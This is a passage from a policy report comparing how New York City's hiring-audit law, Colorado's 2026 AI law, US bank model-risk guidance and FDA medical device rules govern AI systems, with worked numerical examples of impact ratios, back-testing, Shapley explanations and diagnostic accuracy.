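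The audit also doesn't cover disability, age or pregnancy. A video-interview tool that gave lower scores to people with a speech impairment could still have perfect ratios for sex and race. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying helped keep these characteristics out of the law.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the city doesn't let auditors infer it. In 83% of the audits, some of this information was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference it could make. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x more applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between these limits:

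s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Suppose the software in the example with 200 men and 200 women also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 16% to 36%, and their ratio from 0.53 to 1.20. Under this kind of deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the real audits that disclosed how much data was missing could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

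The law makes auditing cheaper by letting auditors pool records from several employers that use the same software. One audit can then serve many of a vendor's customers, which helps the rule scale. But employers set different pass marks, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. An employer with a serious problem could be hard to spot in the pooled figures.

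### Employers decide whether the law applies

Under the department's rule, software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 30%, and an interview and a written test 35% each, doesn't need an audit, even though the score could still determine who gets the job.

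Outsiders rarely see these weights. An employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to register its software or explain its reasoning to anyone. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion" and cites a count of only 19 audits published in the law's first six months. Employers have a reason to decide they are exempt, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim.

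Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues put the number of distinct audit reports at 13. An employer with no audit on its website might be breaking the law, might not use such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the law's definition. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

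Even the published audits are hard to find. Gerchick's team of six spent hundreds of hours searching and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes AI. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and the city keeps no public archive. Consumer Reports, a partner in the student study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the documents. Gerchick and one co-author work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on these issues, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results.

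### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's helpline. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, so they never reached the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer suspected of the violation, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

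The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones, in areas such as the bias auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which may explain much of the difference. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so neither count covers employers that published nothing.

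The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. The low number is weak evidence that employers complied, because a rejected applicant who received no notice has no way of knowing that software was involved. An employer that used unaudited software every day for a year could owe up to $546,500 in fines, but if the city caught only one such employer in a thousand, the expected fine would be about $550.

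The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and it cited limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations beyond complaints or to study why complaints were so rare. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the company review matches DLA Piper's.

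### What changed in 2026

The department now has more capacity to investigate. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a briefing for companies, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

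The department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, now tells people they can report a missing audit, summary or notice, and links to an online complaint form. It still refers employers to the 2021 law. More investigators may catch employers that ignore the law, but they cannot act against employers that legitimately fall outside its definition, or against one that publishes a very low ratio and keeps using its software.

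### Colorado's broader duty

Colorado's original AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in employment and several other fields. In theory, this duty could have covered the disabled applicants whom New York's ratio leaves out. The act would also have required risk management and impact assessments, which businesses criticised as too broad, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*.

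The act never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The new duties start on 1 January 2027.

The replacement followed several years of negotiation. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, one side wanted more AI regulation to protect consumers, while the other feared heavy costs for companies with staff or customers in Colorado. Many in the technology industry warned that firms would avoid the state. Federal hostility continued after the repeal. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a federal proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

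The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mostly requires companies to inform people. It covers software that influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. A company must tell people that it uses such software. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision.

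Colorado's definition is harder to avoid than New York's. It covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so it would probably apply to the employer that gives its software a weight of 30%. Colorado also requires human reviewers to have training, the power to overrule the decision and access to the main evidence, and they must not simply defer to the software. But companies have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which gives them room to refuse.

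Colorado's law has no equivalent of New York City's impact ratio. A rejected applicant in Colorado may learn that software contributed to the decision, but not whether the software rejects women or older people more often than others.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies will first get 60 days' notice to fix a problem, according to a bill summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The attorney general published draft rules in October 2026 and said that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this phrase is undefined and doesn't bind the attorney general. The Chamber wants the duties to start at least a year after the final rules appear.

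Technology and banking groups also worry about conflicts with existing laws, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. The law already partly addresses this by letting lenders use the notices that federal credit law requires, if those notices contain the same information. The Chamber's complaint about timing is reasonable, because companies can't design an explanation before they know what it must contain. But the 60 days to fix mistakes should protect most firms that make an honest attempt, which weakens the case for waiting another year.

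## Model risk guidance for banks in the United States

US bank regulators have spent 15 years supervising banks' statistical models through guidance that sets no numerical thresholds and isn't legally binding. Banks and their suppliers nevertheless relied on it heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). New York City, by contrast, wrote a precise formula for hiring software but hardly checked whether employers used it.

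The best-known guidance, SR 11-7, is no longer in force. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026, all three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps many of the same ideas but is less demanding, and it does not cover generative AI (which produces text or images) or AI agents.

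### The 2011 guidance, applied to a credit-scoring model

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. It defined model risk as the potential for harm from a model that is wrong or misused. For example, a bank might misuse a good model of its existing customers by applying it to people it knows nothing about.

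The guidance relied on "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. These reviewers need competence, enough influence that managers can't ignore them, and the right incentives, which they lack if their bonuses depend on launching the loan.

Suppose a bank wants a model to estimate each applicant's chance of defaulting on a personal loan within a year. Under the 2011 guidance, the developers would start by writing down the model's purpose. They would then check that their data suited that purpose and document any gaps. One gap is unavoidable, because the bank has no repayment records for people it turned away. The developers would also test the model under extreme conditions, such as a sharp rise in unemployment.

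Next, people who didn't build the model and had no stake in its approval would validate it. They would examine its design and assumptions and run their own tests. A single test is rarely enough. For example, suppose a model predicts default rates of 2% for one group of borrowers and 4% for another, but the true rates are 4% and 8%. The model would pass a test of whether it ranks the groups correctly, even though the bank would have twice as many defaults as it expected. If the validators found serious faults, the bank was supposed to keep the model out of use or tightly restrict it until the faults were fixed.

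Once the model was in use, the bank would compare the model's estimates with other sources, such as credit bureau data, and record how often loan officers overruled it. If the officers' decisions consistently turned out better than the model's, the model probably needed revision.

The bank would also back-test the model by comparing its forecasts with actual results. Suppose the model predicted that 400 of 10,000 borrowers would default, but 520 did. Chance alone would usually produce between about 360 and 440 defaults if borrowers defaulted independently, but a recession hits many of them at once. The validators would have to work out whether the model had missed something or the economy had changed. If the bank adjusted the model, it would test the old and new versions side by side against actual results.

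The guidance also said each bank should keep an inventory of its models, with their purposes, restrictions, responsible staff and validation dates. The board of directors had ultimate responsibility for the bank's system for managing model risk, and internal auditors checked whether it worked. A bank that bought its credit model from a supplier still had to validate how it used the model, even if the supplier kept the code secret. It could do this by changing the inputs to see how the score responded, and by comparing the results with its own loan records.

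These are mostly process requirements, specific enough that an examiner can check whether a validation report exists, who wrote it and what the bank did about its findings. But the guidance left each bank to decide how much error to accept. In the example, defaults were 30% above the forecast. A bank with a 10% limit would rebuild its model and a bank with a 50% limit would not, and both could be following the guidance.

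### What the 2026 guidance changed

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods that meet the definition | Only "complex" ones, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
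| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible | No section on the board |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new guidance retains effective challenge, testing, validation and monitoring. Validation still generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent business need can use the model before then if it adds suitable controls.

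Because the guidance excludes generative AI, its coverage depends on the technology a bank chooses. It covers a conventional statistical model that scores loan applications, but not a language model that reads the same applications and recommends a decision. The agencies excluded generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", and expect banks to choose suitable controls for them under their own risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises this for leaving bankers to sort out the risks of agents themselves. In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

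The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). (The title uses the Trump administration's name for AI.) The framework covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and other ordinary banking work. Examiners are to consider what would happen if a system failed, how much it can do on its own and how closely people supervise it. The OCC (2026) notes that a simple program that can initiate payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

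This is a sensible way to rank risks, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't set supervisory expectations for banks. Examiners have a list of things to consider, but banks still have no agreed standard for testing an AI agent. Harker's *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

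### How examiners enforce guidance that isn't binding

Examiners can read a bank's internal records and question its staff. If they find a serious weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", which goes to the board, and the bank has to correct the weakness. This is backed by a binding law that lets federal regulators act against any "unsafe or unsound practice" with fines, orders to stop and, in extreme cases, the loss of deposit insurance. In the 2011 guidance, regulators described what they considered safe practice, so a bank that ignored it risked such action even though the guidance itself carried no penalty.

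Banks complained that examiners treated guidance as law, and two trade groups petitioned for a formal rule. In January 2021 several agencies confirmed that they do not "issue supervisory criticisms based on non-compliance with supervisory guidance", according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Issue Final Rules Clarifying Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021). The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) followed in April. Regulators could still use guidance to explain what they expected. In practice, an examiner could no longer criticise a bank simply for departing from SR 11-7, but could argue that using an unvalidated credit model was unsafe.

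That argument became harder to make in 2026. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) defines an unsafe or unsound practice as one that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and either has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or presents a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. An examiner can issue a matter requiring attention if they could reasonably expect such harm, or if the bank has broken a banking law. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

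In the credit-scoring example, suppose each loan was for $20,000 and the bank loses 60% of a loan when a borrower defaults. The 120 unexpected defaults would cost $1.44 million. For a bank with $5 billion of capital, that is about 0.03%, so an examiner would struggle to call the harm material. If the same error affected $20 billion of loans, it would cost $144 million, or nearly 3% of the bank's capital, and the examiner would have a much stronger case.

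For lesser weaknesses, examiners can only offer a "supervisory observation". The bank doesn't have to act on it, and examiners may not track whether it does or escalate the observation just because the bank ignored it. They can still consider the underlying facts when they rate the bank.

The agencies argue that the new test will focus attention on the risks that cause banks to fail. They say it would have let examiners act on the exposure to rising interest rates at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. Opponents replied that weak procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, but the agencies said this was inconsistent with their experience. The agencies also declined to put a number on "material" or "likely", so examiners may still disagree about the same case.

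The opponents have the better argument about models. Validation is useful mainly for catching errors before they cost money, and an examiner who has to show a likely material loss may have to wait until the error has spread. The OCC accepts that the rule could delay the discovery of some risks but considers this unlikely. It expects to issue fewer findings and to save banks more than $100 million a year. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap the new limits because of the growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

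### The duty to explain a refusal

Lenders also have a binding duty to explain credit refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses consumer credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to get them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the lender's qualifying score is not enough. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that lending laws apply whether a lender uses AI or pencil and paper.

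A traditional scorecard gives each fact about the applicant a fixed number of points, so the bank can fairly easily see where the applicant lost the most points. In a more complex model, the effect of one fact may depend on another.

Suppose a bank requires a score of 60, and an applicant with low debt and a long-held job would score 80. High debt alone or a new job alone lowers the score to 75, but the two together lower it to 40, so the applicant is rejected. If the bank first removes the high debt from its calculation, the score rises by 35 points, and removing the new job then adds only 5, which makes debt look like the main reason. If the bank removes the new job first, the job looks like the main reason. One common method, the Shapley value, averages the two orders and gives each factor 20 points. This is a reasonable convention, but another method could produce a different rejection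 letter from the same model.

An examiner can test part of a refusal notice. If the notice lists high debt as a reason, the examiner can lower the debt figure, rerun the model and see whether the score improves. This requires the bank to keep the applicant's data and the version of the model it used. Some industry representatives told GAO that they wanted clearer expectations about refusal notices and explainability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer finance law, had issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on refusal notices for decisions made with complex models.

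Regulation B is easier to enforce than the model guidance because the applicant sees the evidence and can sue. But it doesn't require the model to be accurate or the stated reason to be a good one. The CFPB is mainly responsible for enforcing it at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, so the OCC and FDIC will not issue matters requiring attention over breaches of consumer finance law at those banks, which are also the ones the model guidance is mostly for.

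### Evidence from examinations

GAO found some signs that supervision affects what financial firms do. Firms told GAO they were more cautious about using AI where they needed reliability or clear explanations, or where they weren't sure how the regulations applied. GAO also judged that the bank regulators' guidance on models generally matched leading practices for AI. However, its interviews don't represent the whole industry, and it published the report in May 2025, before the regulators replaced the guidance.

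The OCC, which supervises nearly 1,000 institutions, had issued 17 AI-related matters requiring attention since its 2020 fiscal year, or roughly three a year. The low number could mean that banks managed AI well, that few used it for important decisions, or that examiners seldom looked closely. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many AI systems the examiners reviewed.

A review of seven large banks between 2019 and 2023 found that many had satisfactory risk management for their AI models, and the OCC issued no matters requiring attention. But some banks had classified AI models as low risk, which could mean less frequent checks, and some risk assessments left out problems specific to AI. All seven provided only limited information about how they tested for bias and unfair lending. These banks had worked under the 2011 guidance for years, so it seems to have been better at getting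 them to manage models in general than to check who the models harmed.

Bank regulators can examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) has no equivalent power over suppliers to credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members. It can ask a credit union how it chose a lending model but can't inspect the company that built it. This gap matters because credit unions typically can't afford to develop AI and buy it instead. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office asked Congress to consider giving the NCUA the power to examine suppliers, but Congress hadn't done so by February 2025.

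The National Credit Union Administration's (NCUA) model risk guidance covered only interest-rate risk. In one case, it wrote to a credit union about an AI program that approved loans instantly without checks such as verifying income. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended broader guidance, and the NCUA generally agreed.

### Secrecy, cost and the supply of examiners

Bank supervision is largely confidential. A customer can't find out whether examiners criticised the model that refused them a loan, and researchers can't compare how examiners treated different banks. The OCC did not publish its internal manual on matters requiring attention until August 2026, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026). Some secrecy is justified because news of a serious finding could start a run on a bank, but that is no reason to withhold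 totals. GAO's count of 17 findings named no banks, and regulators could publish similar figures every year, along with the number of models examined.

Small banks have a stronger complaint about cost. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to review each model yearly. The review could simply confirm earlier work, but some readers thought it had to be a full validation. The OCC later corrected this reading for community banks, as FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes. An outside validation that took 200 hours at $250 an hour would cost $50,000, which is $100 per loan for a bank that makes 500 loans with the model and 10 cents per loan for one that makes 500,000.

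Focusing the guidance on banks with more than $30 billion in assets removes much of this burden, but a faulty model can still harm a small bank's customers. Examining the supplier once would cost less than having 200 small banks each validate the same product, though each bank would still have to check that the product suited its own borrowers.

The approach also needs far more inspectors than most regulators have. Teams of examiners have long worked year-round at the largest US banks, and the OCC and FDIC assume in their rule that even small FDIC-supervised banks are examined every 12 to 18 months. For these small banks, which number fewer than 2,000, that means at least 1,300 examinations a year. By comparison, New York City's review of hiring software covered 32 companies. A city or a hospital regulator that copied the bank guidance without the examiners would have little more than detailed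 voluntary principles.

Banks also have an unusually strong reason of their own to check credit models, because they lose money when borrowers default and usually find out within a few years. But they get this feedback only on loans they make. If a model wrongly rejects someone who would have repaid, the bank loses a little interest income and probably never learns of the mistake.

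## Medical device rules for AI at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, reviews most AI medical devices before anyone can sell them, whereas bank examiners mostly check models that banks already use. A company that can't produce the evidence the FDA requires therefore can't sell its device. By 5 December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices, 78% of them for radiology, as Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues report in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026).

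### Risk classes and routes to market

US law divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, which only have to meet general controls, including accurate labelling and registration with the FDA. Class II devices, which include most AI software for reading scans, carry more risk and usually also have to meet special controls, which are binding requirements that the FDA writes for a specific type of device. Class III covers the riskiest products, such as pacemakers. Companies need premarket approval to sell these, and getting it normally requires clinical trials.

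A new kind of device starts in class III even if it poses little risk. The Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), an order on heart-imaging software, explains how a company can get such a device moved to a lower class. The company requests a De Novo classification, and the FDA decides whether general and special controls would make the device reasonably safe and effective. If so, the FDA moves it to class I or II and writes any special controls it needs.

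Competitors can then use the quicker 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed 903 AI devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* and found that 877 had reached the market this way. Another 22 went through De Novo, and two had premarket approval.

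Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the 510(k) route lets weak evidence pass from one product to the next. Suppose the first device of a type finds 90% of tumours, and reviewers accept a new device as equivalent if its detection rate is two percentage points lower. If each new device is compared only with the one before, the fifth successor could find only 80%. Windecker and colleagues add that a company can use a voluntarily recalled device as its predicate, the older device with which the new one is compared.

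Special controls limit this problem, because every later device of the type must have its own evidence that it meets them. A device that doesn't meet them falls back into class III, and the company can't sell it without premarket approval. Once devices are on sale, companies usually recall faulty ones voluntarily, but the FDA can order a recall if they refuse, as Chen, Teng and colleagues explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025).

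### Special controls for two types of software

On 30 November 2026 the FDA published final orders for two types of software, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). The first helps doctors who treat liver tumours by ablation (destroying tissue with heat). The treated area keeps changing after the procedure, so the software uses ultrasound images to predict what a CT scan will show 24 hours later. The second looks for lesions in video from a capsule camera that the patient swallows.

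The FDA set the special controls in December 2023, when it authorised the first product of each type. The table draws on the decision summaries for those products: *BioTraceIO Lite*, in a copy from the consultancy Innolitics, and the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for NaviCam ProScan*.

| | Ablation-response software | Capsule-endoscopy software |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical testing | Must evaluate how well the software shows and predicts the treated area | Must show that the software "performs as intended" on the intended patients |
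| Test data | No rule on where the data come from | Representative patients, from sites that supplied no training data |
| Measures | Accuracy, with no named statistic | Objective measures, such as results per patient, per lesion and per image |
| Minimum score | None | None |
| Software tested without a doctor | Not specified | Required |
| Study after sale | Not specified | Required unless the FDA waives it |
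| Labelling | Workflow, limits of the test population and trial results | Trial results and warnings against relying too much on the software |

The company behind the ablation software tested it on 50 patients at six US sites. It used the Dice coefficient, which measures how closely two areas match:

Dice = 2 × overlap ÷ (predicted area + actual area)

If the software predicts an area of 10 cm², the next day's scan shows 10 cm², and the two areas overlap by 8 cm², the Dice coefficient is 80%. The software averaged 85.5%, compared with 76.8% for the usual method, a CT scan taken straight after the procedure. But the special controls don't mention the Dice coefficient, so a competitor could propose a different measure, which would make the two products hard to compare.

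The capsule software shows why a rule also has to specify what testers should count. In the company's own tests, the software correctly passed 97.5% of normal images but wrongly flagged 56 of 89 patients who had no lesions, a pass rate of only 37%. Both figures are correct, because each patient's video contains many images and a single false alarm is enough to flag the patient. If the errors were independent, 40 normal images per patient would be enough to produce the lower figure (0.9754⁴⁰ is about 37%). A company that could choose between counting images and counting patients would presumably advertise the higher figure.

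In a European trial, 133 patients swallowed the capsule, and doctors read each video with and without the software. Of the 105 patients with significant lesions, doctors missed 22 without the software and seven with it. Average reading time fell from about 34 minutes to under four with the software.

These results are impressive, but FDA reviewers listed several gaps in the evidence. All the doctors in the trial had read more than 500 capsule videos, and less experienced doctors might trust the software too much. The trial didn't measure how the software performed without a doctor. Five of the 22 doctors also sat on the panel that decided the correct answers. The FDA still authorised the software, but required the company to run a further study after launch and update the label with the results.

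The FDA took about 35 months to add each set of controls to the Code of Federal Regulations, though it took almost 40 for the heart-imaging software and less time for software that finds lesions during a colonoscopy. It first authorised the colonoscopy software in April 2021, and the final order was published in January 2023 (Federal Register, 2023).

The delay does not postpone the controls, which later products of the type must meet from the date of the first decision. The FDA database lists a second capsule reader cleared in March 2026, and RegDataLab's *QZL — Post-Ablation Tissue Response Prediction Software* lists a newer version of the ablation software cleared in December 2024. However, a company or hospital that looked only in the Code would not have found the requirements.

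The law also gives the FDA 120 days to decide a De Novo request. The heart, capsule and ablation products took 149, 242 and 267 days, although these totals may include time the FDA spent waiting for answers from the companies.

### IDx-DR and its numerical targets

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. In April 2018 it became the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic receive a recommendation either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in a year.

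Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and colleagues described the trial in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs after brief training. An independent reading centre at the University of Wisconsin used more detailed images to decide who really had more than mild retinopathy.

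Before the trial, the researchers set targets of 85% for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software correctly flags, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without it whom the software correctly clears. Among the 819 people with usable results, the software flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. Adjusted for the trial's recruitment of extra high-risk patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

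The software beat both targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from about 82% to 91%, so the true sensitivity could have been below 85%.

The targets were in the trial protocol, and the results are in the FDA's decision and the product's labelling. The special controls for this type of device require a company to report sensitivity, specificity and related figures with confidence intervals, but set no minimum. A competitor can propose its own targets, and the FDA judges case by case whether the results are good enough. This lets reviewers consider how clinics will use the product, but patients can't look up the lowest acceptable score.

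### Why the right threshold depends on the patients

A doctor who receives a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

About a quarter of the people in the IDx-DR trial had the disease. The table applies the trial's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people at that prevalence and at a lower one.

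| | 25% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 250 | 100 |
| Correct positive results | 218 | 87 |
| False positive results | 70 | 84 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 76% | 51% |
| Missed cases | 32 | 13 |

The software is identical in both columns, but at the lower prevalence almost half of its positive results are wrong. Its specificity would have to rise from 90.7% to about 97% for 76% of them to be correct again. At the same prevalence, a device that only just met the trial's two targets would be correct in about 35% of its positive results.

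Whether 51% is good enough depends on the consequences of an error. A false positive from IDx-DR leads to an unnecessary appointment with an eye specialist, while a patient whose case is missed could lose their sight, so most people would probably accept quite a few false alarms. They would not accept 51% from software that sent patients straight to surgery.

This is a good argument against one accuracy threshold for all medical AI, but a weaker one against a minimum for each type of device. Special controls are narrower than sector profiles and already apply to a single type of device with a stated purpose. For a common use such as diabetic eye screening, the FDA could publish a minimum sensitivity and specificity, along with the prevalence it assumed. The main risk is that companies would aim for the minimum even after better performance became possible.

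### Changing a device after authorisation

A company normally needs a new 510(k) clearance before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For AI software that developers retrain often, this could mean frequent applications. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a set of future changes in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

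The heart-imaging software was the first of its type with such a plan. It uses ultrasound to estimate the ejection fraction, the percentage of blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. Suppose its maker wants to support a new brand of ultrasound scanner later. An illustrative plan could look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retrain the software on images from the new scanner, without changing its purpose or intended patients. |
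| Test protocol | Test it on 500 new patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, and compare its estimates with those of three experts. |
| Acceptance criteria | The average error must be at most 6 percentage points overall and 8 in any patient group, and no worse than the current version's on existing scanners. |
| Impact assessment | Set out the benefits and risks of the change, including how it could affect other features, and how the company will control those risks. |

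The company retrains the software, runs the tests and compares the results with the criteria. If the average error is 5 points and the software meets the other criteria, the company can release the update without a new application. If the error is 7 points, the company has to improve the software or keep the old version. If it wants the software to detect heart valve disease as well, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan doesn't cover a new purpose.

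The Federal Register order makes the plan part of the special controls. A company must document the planned changes and how it will test them, and assess the risks of those changes. On the label, it must state that the device has a plan, describe the changes made so far and their effect on performance, include a version history and explain how users will hear about updates. This is much more information than customers get from the general-purpose AI companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study.

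The order leaves the acceptance criteria to each plan, so two companies with similar products may have to meet different criteria. Each company also runs its own tests, so a good protocol limits how many versions the company can test on the same 500 patients.

### What recalls show about weak evidence

Three studies examined whether companies recall AI devices more often when there is little public evidence for them. All three draw on the FDA's list of AI devices, so they overlap heavily and aren't independent confirmations.

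*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

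About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. Part of the reason is that most AI devices are new, so they have had little time for a late recall. But Lee and colleagues' estimates, which allow for this, still show a higher risk early on, with companies recalling 3.4% of devices in the first year and about 1.5% a year over the next two.

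Windecker and colleagues counted 43 recalled devices among the 903 on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. They also recorded whether each device's public FDA summary reported a clinical performance study. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed the same 903 devices from authorisation to recall and compared their characteristics.

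| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Summary doesn't say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

In the first three rows, the risk of recall is two-thirds lower for devices with a clinical study. The last two rows suggest that some of this difference could come from hardware, because devices with hardware can also be recalled for a faulty battery or a loose part, and they may be less likely to have a clinical study. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their figure of 2.8 could be too high for the same reason.

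Ren and colleagues adjusted for it, and the link with clinical evidence became much weaker. Devices whose summaries didn't say whether there was a study had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with one. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect, or even a slightly lower risk. Ren and colleagues still describe this as an increased likelihood of recall, because they counted any ratio with at least an 80% probability of being above 1.

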